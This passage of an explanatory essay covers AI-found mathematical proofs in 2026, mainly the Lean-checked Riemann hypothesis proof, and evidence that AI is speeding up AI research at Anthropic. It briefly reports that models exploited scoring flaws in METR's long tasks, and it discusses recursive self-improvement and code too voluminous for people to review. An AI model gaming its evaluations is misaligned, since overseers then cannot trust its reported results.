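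The systems that produced these designs also had narrow abilities. AlphaZero is far better than any person at chess but can do little else, and Urania can only arrange optical parts. The AI systems that proved major theorems in 2026 have much broader abilities, so their proofs are a better test of whether people can follow the work of a more capable mind.

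## Have people understood the proofs AI found in 2026?

Physicists who can't explain one of Urania's detectors can't be sure that it would work, because their simulation may leave something out. Proofs largely avoid this problem because software can verify them before anyone understands them, which lets researchers observe correctness and understanding separately. A proof also has no physical properties that people could fail to measure, as they may have with Thompson's circuit.

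AI systems produced many important proofs in 2026. Understanding AI traces them from May, when an OpenAI model settled a fairly famous geometry problem. In September the company solved the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations for flowing liquids and gases, and in October it released 706 results at once. On November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

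### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language and proof checker that accepts a mathematical argument only if every step follows. A small part of the software, the kernel, compares each step with a fixed set of logical rules. An AI system can try thousands of arguments, because the kernel will reject the bad ones. People who rely on the result have to trust the kernel and a few axioms, but not whoever wrote the proof.

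Checking a proof also costs far less than finding one. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that anyone can check the proof by running Lean, while only organizations that can spend as much as OpenAI could produce similar results.

As the Hindustan Times explains, Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so a person must still read that statement and confirm that it is the real problem. This was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, shows that two files contain the whole claim and that the other 175,185 support it. The hypothesis was also already in Mathlib, the mathematical library that Lean users share, so Alpöge could prove a version that other people had written. Mathematicians could therefore know exactly what he and Claude had proved without knowing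 how the proof worked.

### An older worry about long proofs

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions always differ. They reduced the problem to nearly two thousand cases and used a computer to check them. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof should be surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can go through it themselves. He thought Appel and Haken had filled a gap in their argument with something like an experiment. He asked whether people would believe a supercomputer's proof that ordinary arithmetic contains a contradiction, if the proof was too long and complex for any mathematician to understand.

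The philosopher Paul Teller replied that surveyability comes in degrees and depends on the reader. Nobody rejects a proof because students find it hard, so difficulty for professionals is not enough reason to reject one either.

Lean deals with much of Tymoczko's worry about mistakes, because people can study its kernel even if they can't study the proof. Since Tymoczko raised that worry, mathematicians have used proof checkers to confirm the four-color theorem. But a proof that nobody has studied still doesn't show people why the theorem is true.

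The length of a first proof is a poor guide to how long an explanation has to be. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to nearly prove that equations of the fifth degree have no general formula for their solutions, and mathematicians mostly ignored him. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved it in six pages. Nobody has found a short version of some other proofs, such as the one for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. That proof took well over 10,000 journal pages.

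### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is too high by only 38,263. If the hypothesis is true, the error in estimating the number of primes below any number never gets much larger than that number's square root, which for a trillion is a million. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, which extends the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to nearly all complex numbers *s*. The points where the function equals zero, called its zeros, determine how the count of primes fluctuates. Some zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that all the others have a real part of one half, which puts them on a line called the "critical line".

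Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, developed the proof with an internal version of Claude between October 6 and November 16. On November 20 he posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more Lean than people had ever written. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis, which concerns a wider family of functions. Alpöge wrote that he steered the work toward a situation like a simpler problem he understood, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He warned that his summary of the parts in which Claude was the expert might make no sense.

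The checks took about a day. By November 21, Rubinstein had compiled all 175,187 files and checked them with Lean's kernel and a second, independently written one, with no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The same day, the Lean FRO, a nonprofit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative said they had full confidence in the proof. According to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*, dozens of people had built the library independently. Testers also checked an exported copy of the proof, in case the source files contained malicious code. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who took part in the checking, told the Hindustan Times that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but did not know what it was.

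Several outlets reported that a prose version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Techno-Science (2026) reports that Alpöge said on November 23 that this figure was a joke and apologized for the confusion. The 17 million lines of code are real, but a day later he admitted that the code was "full of garbage".

On November 25, Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published two much shorter versions that prove the same theorems. By the next day, six checking programs had accepted the compact version. The table shows how long it would take to read each version at one line a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

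| Version | Lines of Lean | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original, November 20 | about 17 million | 142 years |
| Readable, November 25 | about 300,000 | 2.5 years |
| Compact, November 25 | about 76,000 | 8 months |

A minute is probably too little time to read many of the compact lines. Even so, the proof went from too long for anyone to read in a lifetime on November 20 to short enough five days later. The length of a first version is only an upper limit on an argument's Kolmogorov complexity, and here that limit was more than 200 times too high. Formal proofs are also longer than those mathematicians write for each other. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) calls the ratio of the two lengths the de Bruijn factor and says it is probably very large in some fields.

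### The idea of the proof

A nonzero whole number divisible by 1,000 must be at least 1,000 in size. So if a mathematician builds a nonzero whole number and shows that it is small, it can't be divisible by a large one. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a tension of this kind, between high divisibility and limited size, as one of the proof's central ideas.

Alpöge calls the proof a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who found a simpler proof of a version of the hypothesis for finite number systems. That version concerns how many solutions an equation has. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, and a root where it vanishes ten times over counts as ten. So if a polynomial of degree 1,000 vanishes ten times over at every solution of the equation, there are at most 100 solutions.

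This repeated vanishing, or multiplicity, is hard to imitate with whole numbers, and Alpöge compares doing so to differentiating them. He and Claude instead use a chain of "theta lifts", which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift makes the resulting objects more divisible by certain primes. Alpöge and Claude compare that divisibility with the objects' size to limit *R*, the amount by which a weighted count of primes up to *x* exceeds its expected value.

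A longer chain magnifies *R*, which makes it easier to limit, but also adds errors that grow with the square of the chain's length. As a simplified example, suppose that a chain of *m* lifts gives *mR* ≤ *x* + *m*², so *R* ≤ *x*/*m* + *m*. If *x* is a million, chains of 10 and 100,000 lifts both show only that *R* is at most 100,010, while a chain of 1,000 lifts, the square root of a million, lowers the limit to 2,000. Claude suggested a chain of about √*x* lifts, and Alpöge picked out this step as the one that would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

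*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, explains how the limit on *R* leads to the hypothesis. A zero to the right of the critical line would repeatedly push the count of primes above this limit, so there can't be one. The zeros that matter come in pairs that mirror each other across the line, so there can't be any to the left either.

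### How much of the proof people understand

Naskręcki's guide divides the proof into 14 components. Lean can check the last part of the argument separately by treating the limit on *R* as an assumption. Specialists can therefore share the work of understanding the proof, as they share the work of understanding an airliner.

Most of the difficulty is in the limit. Rubinstein published a 164-page guide on November 21 and a 265-page version the next day. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality and two other estimates. It reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses in classical terms but proves none of them outright. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists later accounts, including Rubinstein's 45-page outline of the shortened proof and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola that specifies which steps it takes on trust.

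On December 2 the Berkeley mathematician Olga Holtz posted a short derivation, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026). She shows that most of the argument can be short, but states in her abstract that she does not derive the arithmetic bound, the hardest part, which she leaves to the Lean proof. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), which puts her derivation at six pages, nonetheless presents it as the missing piece that makes the discovery accessible.

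A team in Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević has since written up the whole proof as an article. In srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, Slijepčević estimates that the first summaries covered only 15 to 20% of the proof. They left out the construction of the chain, or "theta tower", where he thinks the most valuable ideas are. He says a professional mathematician could now read and check everything, though it would probably take several years.

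If that estimate is right, people could understand the proof in practice. But Slijepčević was describing his own team's work, and nobody has yet done the years of reading. Even someone who checked every line might know that each step was right without seeing why the proof works, like the clerk who runs a language model by hand. Parts of the proof are best described as not yet understood.

Two weeks is very little time for a proof of this size. Experts needed about three years to check Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, even though he had written it himself and could answer questions about it.

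Alpöge's difficulty is weak evidence of a limit on human understanding. He writes that he has little mastery of automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, which are central to the proof, but other mathematicians specialize in them. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the proof contains basically all the number theory of the last 50 years. No individual knows all of that well, and Claude's main advantage may have been its ability to draw on so much of it at once.

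It is less clear whether the proof also contains a new kind of idea. The Fields medalist Terence Tao said in March that a proof would probably need new mathematics or a new connection between fields. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's deep search, though he isn't a mathematician and produced his analysis automatically. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard thought it too early to say how much of the proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques. If it mostly uses existing techniques, specialists should be able to explain it between them.

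People already understand one of the ideas that led to the proof. Alpöge had found a new proof of a theorem of Pierre Deligne, a broad analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for finite number systems, and sketched it in a footnote. Someone then posted an expanded account written by an AI system. Zhang (2026) found that account poorly polished and rewrote the main case in about five pages in *Notes on an elementary proof of Weil II from Hexagon*.

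Zhang's central step bounds a sum over several variables. Suppose there are ten, each of which can take *q* values, so the sum has *q*¹⁰ terms. If each term has a size of at most 1 and they all point the same way, they can add up to *q*¹⁰. But if a chain such as *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂*x*₃ + … links the variables, the terms cancel enough that the total is at most *q*^5.5. Linking the variables in separate pairs, as in *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃*x*₄ + …, guarantees only a bound of *q*^7.5, which Zhang points out isn't enough to prove the theorem. So mathematicians know what would go wrong if they changed this part of the proof, which is a good sign that they understand it. The idea of using a chain also led Alpöge and Claude to try chains of theta lifts.

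### Proofs that people understood sooner

In August an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but Anthropic reports that it raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, Lamzouri (2026) found Claude's argument intricate and its main mechanism hard to see. On September 2 he posted a shorter proof, which replaces a framework of matrices with one inequality and then applies a known theorem directly.

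In *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, Ye (2026) later found another proof based on older papers, and asks whether someone could have combined those papers' methods 26 years before Claude. If so, people had simply not foreseen the result.

Mathematicians were even quicker to use the result from May, an OpenAI model's counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers adapted the counterexample's main technique a week later to disprove another major conjecture. This is better evidence that they understood the technique than repeating it would be.

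OpenAI's quasi-Riemann result of October, released with a 199-page paper written by AI, was a step toward the full hypothesis. It showed that no zeros lie beyond a certain line to the right of the critical line. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told the Hindustan Times that the proof used many things people had toyed with but not put together, whereas Alpöge and Claude's proof seemed to have completely different ingredients.

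Others have since built on the quasi-Riemann result. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several people who formalized that result in Lean or refined it. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026) gives another proof. The author supplied the idea, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first version, and the author improved it.

Some results need hardly any proof because the answer is an object that people can test. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a formula that Alpöge found with Claude Fable 5. The formula turns any three complex numbers into three others. It changes volumes by the same factor everywhere, yet sends two different points to the same place. This disproves the Jacobian conjecture, which was that no such formula exists. Anyone who knows enough algebra can check the formula, though checking it wouldn't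 show them how to find another.

Experts look first at the results they care about most, so these cases are not a random sample. McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs in OpenAI's October release and checked that they were internally consistent, but says he understood none of them. Nobody has counted how many of the 706 results anyone understands.

### AI as the explainer

AI systems did much of the work of explaining the Riemann proof. Claude helped shorten it, and Rubinstein wrote his guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini. In Zagreb, several dozen AI agents worked on the Lean code for four days, while mathematicians sent hundreds of prompts to keep them from getting lost. This comes close to the "Teacher AI" that Krenn and Champion wanted for science.

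The explanations vary in quality. McBurnett quotes Tao as calling AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed", because it tends to dwell on trivial points and rush past the interesting ones. Root.cz reports two further prose versions of the proof, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, which AI largely wrote and no human has fully reviewed. Lean checks the code but not the prose, so a fluent explanation could misdescribe the code. Readers can check the prose against the code themselves, and Naskręcki's guide links each step to the relevant part.

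The Riemann proof is relevant to Urban's prediction that a superintelligent machine could not explain its work to people, though it can't refute that prediction because Claude isn't a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Claude went beyond what its human partner could follow, but within two weeks explanations written with AI had brought other people much closer to following the proof. A system's ability to explain its work can improve along with its ability to do the work.

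### Does a proof have to give understanding?

Many mathematicians were unhappy about these results even though they accepted them as correct. More than 3,000 have signed the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which, according to The Decoder, is a call for researchers to be open about their use of AI tools and to remain responsible for mathematical results. The Riemann proof also lacked the explanation mathematicians had hoped for. Almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis, and the Hindustan Times quotes Maynard as saying, "We really wanted to know why it was true."

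In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further and question whether such a result is a proof in the full sense. They argue that mathematicians value proofs because each person can, in principle, check one without trusting anyone else. This requires that a proof be intelligible and that mathematicians be able to share its ideas. They concede that human proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes.

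A human attempt on the same problem shows how serious the mistakes can be. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a proof of about 940 pages that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole argument also relied on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Mathematicians therefore couldn't rely on Masullo's proof even though they could read it, whereas Alpöge and Claude's proof was reliable before anyone could read it.

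Under De Toffoli and Duede's definition, an argument becomes a proof only once people understand it. This also implies, awkwardly, that the Riemann hypothesis has been gradually turning into a theorem since November 20, although the original code hasn't changed. Teller's point that surveyability depends on the reader applies here too. It seems simpler to call the code a proof and say that people don't fully understand it yet.

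The number theorist Frank Calegari takes roughly this position. The Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Calegari defended Alpöge by imagining a library that holds every possible book. In his analogy, Alpöge had found the volume containing the proof and taken it off the shelf, and the work on the hypothesis could now begin.

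Both sides want to know why the hypothesis is true, so much of their disagreement is about what mathematicians should reward. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao proposes giving less credit for being first and more for what he calls proof digestion, which includes refereeing a result, explaining it, and finally giving it "its right proof rather than its first proof". He expects that as proofs become abundant, people's time to digest them will become scarce. The mathematician Timothy Gowers fears that within a decade or two the literature could grow enormously, with no human community left that truly understands it.

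So far, mathematicians have responded to the most famous results much as Tao hoped. Dozens of people dropped other work to study the Riemann proof, but they couldn't do that for hundreds of results a month. If AI produced that many, most of its proofs might remain unexplained, like most of Urania's detectors.

### Most designs have no exact goal to check

Lean could certify the Riemann proof because mathematicians had already stated the problem exactly. Few practical problems can be stated that way. The Hindustan Times notes that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean. Nobody can write "a drug that is safe for most patients" as a formal statement and have a proof checker verify it, because a drug's safety depends on facts about human bodies that nobody has fully described.

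Engineers can state some goals exactly and prove, for example, that a program always sorts a list correctly or that a bridge in a mathematical model carries a certain load. But the model may omit a crack in the steel, and the program's users may have wanted something other than a sorted list. A search program can exploit such gaps, as Urania did when its creators checked too few frequencies.

Understanding therefore matters more for practical designs than for proofs. A mathematician can safely build on a theorem without knowing why it is true, but an engineer who doesn't know why a machine works can judge it only by its past performance, and may not notice when conditions have changed enough to make it fail.

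## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI systems are designs, and developers increasingly use AI to make them. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. This loop might start with machines whose only advantage over humans is speed or numbers and produce machines that think in ways humans cannot.

AI can assist human researchers, who choose what to try and judge the results, or it can design and train its successor without human help. Some articles, such as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, use the term "recursive self-improvement" only for AI that needs no human help. Nearly all the evidence so far is about AI that assists people. As long as people make the main decisions, they at least know why they built a system the way they did.

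### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026 by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models.

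METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29. The data included test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and internal surveys, according to METR's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's staff also interviewed about 15 key employees, but they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

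METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the statistical interval, presumably because it also allows for misleading benchmark scores.

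### How the index works

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. METR therefore used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same index that Kaplan compared with perplexity. The index uses item response theory, which can put people who took different exams on one scale. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the method can score a model from any subset of the benchmarks.

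The index gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*. In the standard form of the method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores. If *a* is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model one unit higher should score 73%, and one four units higher 98%. Above that level the benchmark hardly distinguishes between models, but a harder one still can, and models that have taken both tests connect the two.

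Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few scores link it to Epoch's public data, which makes it harder to compare Anthropic with other companies.

"Twice as fast" means twice as many points on this scale per year. A point corresponds to a fixed change in the odds of success on a benchmark, adjusted for how sharply that benchmark separates models. As with perplexity, equal distances on the scale need not reflect equal differences in intelligence.

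### Why METR credits AI with most of the acceleration

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Anthropic keeps increasing its training compute, but it was already doing so before October 2025. Steady growth, such as fivefold every year, would have contributed to progress throughout but couldn't explain why progress became faster.

According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started Anthropic's acceleration, but METR did not think these could explain why it lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's progress has gone from one unit a year to two, AI would be responsible for 0.8 of the extra unit, and without AI's help Anthropic would still be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before.

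Some of the evidence for AI's role is public. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. One researcher said Anthropic was finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks", which amounts to making many designs and keeping the best.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. But CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training.

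Anthropic has also estimated how much of its research Claude does from start to finish. According to Rodriguez, the share rose from almost none early in 2026 to about a quarter by August, with humans supervising. This is compatible with METR's finding if most of that quarter was routine work.

### How solid is the doubling?

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was still free to publish its overall conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, but he accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

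METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Its team did not fully agree, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret some of the evidence.

The result also depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Rodriguez says almost every version of the analysis gave about two, so the lowest estimates were probably unusual. One of METR's possible explanations for the 1.4 is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, in which case AI as a whole may have accelerated less than Anthropic did.

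The philosopher Toby Ord offers another reading of the scores. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Suppose a company normally gains 10 points a year, and in one year a very large model adds another 5. The company progresses 1.5 times as fast that year, but it may go back to gaining 10 points the next. When Ord allows for such a jump, he finds that Anthropic is progressing about 1.4 times as fast as before.

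*Over eight months of progress in two*, an earlier analysis of Mythos, raised a similar possibility. It estimated that Anthropic had used about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train the model, roughly in line with the industry's long-term trend but possibly above Anthropic's own. It also suggested that Anthropic might be tuning its models to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores.

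Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic had left in. This is a fair reply, but outsiders would have to trust evidence they can't see. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

The index also covers only tasks that are easy to grade, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. But it can understate progress too. METR notes that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve Millennium Prize problems.

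Most of these objections do not refute an acceleration of about 1.4 times. The case for a doubling depends more on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

### Why employees report much larger gains

Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model gave far higher figures. In informal polls and interviews, they reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what employees had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because employees had put little effort into them.

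Even if the answers were accurate, the company would not progress 12 times as fast. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, because people still have to wait for training runs and agree on what to do next. The work as a whole would go only about twice as fast.

People may also count time saved on work they would not otherwise have done. Someone who makes ten charts in an hour with AI might say it saved a day, although without AI they would have made only one. Averages can also be misleading because a few very high answers pull them up. In an earlier survey of heavy users at Anthropic, the median gain was 2x but the mean was over 3x, according to *wunan's shortform*.

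Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what an earlier figure of a fourfold productivity gain would literally mean. Anthropic would be equally happy keeping its AI tools or giving them all up in exchange for every technical employee doing four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings. The post calls it very unlikely that AI was helping that much.

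METR showed in a 2025 experiment that people can be wrong about whether AI helps them. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the study's summary. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task.

| | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 39% less |
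| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 38% less |
| Programmers' prediction | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterward | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the programmers believed AI had cut the time to about 80. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models, so the experiment is now poor evidence of how useful AI is. It is still good evidence that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

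METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that, with newer AI tools, programmers from METR's first experiment took about 18% less time when they could use AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. Neither result clearly ruled out the possibility that AI had no effect. METR thought the real gains were probably larger, because many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

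METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before being able to do all of it.

### Forty-five times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it. Anthropic warned that the figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

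By the third quarter of 2026 the figure had risen to 45 times, and in September Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Alphabet has reported that AI generates half of the new code at Google.

The better extra code can substitute for researchers' other work, the more it speeds up research. Kwa (2026) argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that if the code is as good as before, eight times as much of it implies that each researcher's output more than doubled. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

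A simple economic model shows how such an estimate works. Suppose research output is proportional to *C*^*s* × *N*^(1−*s*), where *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of other work and *s* is coding's share of the job. If coding is half the job and other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If coding is a third of the job, output doubles.

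The same model gives an implausible result for the newer figure. If coding is half the job, 45 times as much code would make each researcher 6.7 times as productive. A shortage of compute for experiments could explain some of the difference between that and METR's doubling, since researchers with more code to test don't automatically get more machines to test it on. The extra code is probably also worth less per line. One reader of Kwa's post described testing more product ideas than before and finding good ones about as often.

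This growth in code also affects how well people understand AI systems. Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 and now contributes 4,500. Reading 4,500 lines at one line a minute would take 75 hours, so nobody could carefully review a day's output in a day. Even if every line were easy to follow, nobody might have read a growing share of the software that trains AI.

### Longer tasks

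METR also measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Researchers time human experts on a range of mostly software tasks, then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its "50% time horizon". Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks, and that the shortest tasks took people about a second. This let METR compare models as different as GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

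A model with a long time horizon can still be unreliable. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was about 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that they have doubled about every 129 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year, and that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours.

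This acceleration may have had little to do with AI helping to build AI. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that it came from developers rapidly increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning. They can't keep increasing it as quickly once reinforcement learning takes a large share of their total compute, so progress should slow again. The faster trend began well before October 2025, so the increase in reinforcement learning doesn't explain the later acceleration at Anthropic, but it does show that progress can speed up considerably for reasons other than AI helping to build AI.

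Time horizons can't show whether progress has since doubled, because the tasks are no longer hard enough. As of October 2026, METR had no time horizons for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It had also judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours illegitimate, because models had exploited flaws in the scoring.

### AI that improves part of its own training

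Google's AlphaEvolve has slightly sped up the training of the AI models it relies on. It uses Google's Gemini models to suggest changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a way to do one of the calculations used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

These two figures imply that the calculation took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even if AlphaEvolve had made it instant, training would have been only about 5% shorter. To speed up training much more, an AI system has to improve many parts of it. A 1% saving also does very little to help the next model improve its successor.

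Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make some training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Unlike code speed, the choice of which research to pursue has no exact score, and a bad choice may not become obvious until after months of work.

Second Thoughts' *Hyperproductivity* describes teams outside the large AI companies that use AI tools to improve their AI tools, and report that their productivity rises every week. But a person still directs the work, and the teams improve only the software around the model. Using AI to improve AI tools doesn't always help, as ARIA found when it let AI systems write their own search programs.

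The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" toward a more autonomous AI researcher, due by March 2028, that could advance deep learning and alignment.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic had committed to stronger security and monitoring once AI doubled the pace of its research. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said AI had made its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. It was less sure of this than before because its most concrete tests had become too easy for its models, according to Benzinga (2026).

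METR concluded that the public version of that report understated the acceleration. Rodriguez reports that METR got a figure of 1.97 when it analyzed Anthropic's private data. The uncertainty in that figure is far larger than its distance from 2, so nobody could say with confidence whether Anthropic was above or below 2.

Anthropic has since said in its stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current speed and what it expects from its next models. It said it was evaluating the implications. McCandlish had promised on November 5 that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, along with new security measures.

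Anthropic has a financial interest in whether people think AI is speeding up its own development. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the company's business plan, since Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without it. Investors might therefore welcome evidence of acceleration, while regulators might see it as a reason to intervene.

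Anthropic is also paying for much more computing. It has committed to spending $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion of the total due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration up to October 2026, but running huge numbers of AI assistants also takes compute. If Anthropic's progress speeds up again, researchers will have to work out how much of the gain comes from better assistants and how much from running more of them.

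## Could self-improvement carry AI beyond human understanding?

The idea that machines could improve themselves far beyond human ability is much older than language models. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, set it out in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. His argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
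2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
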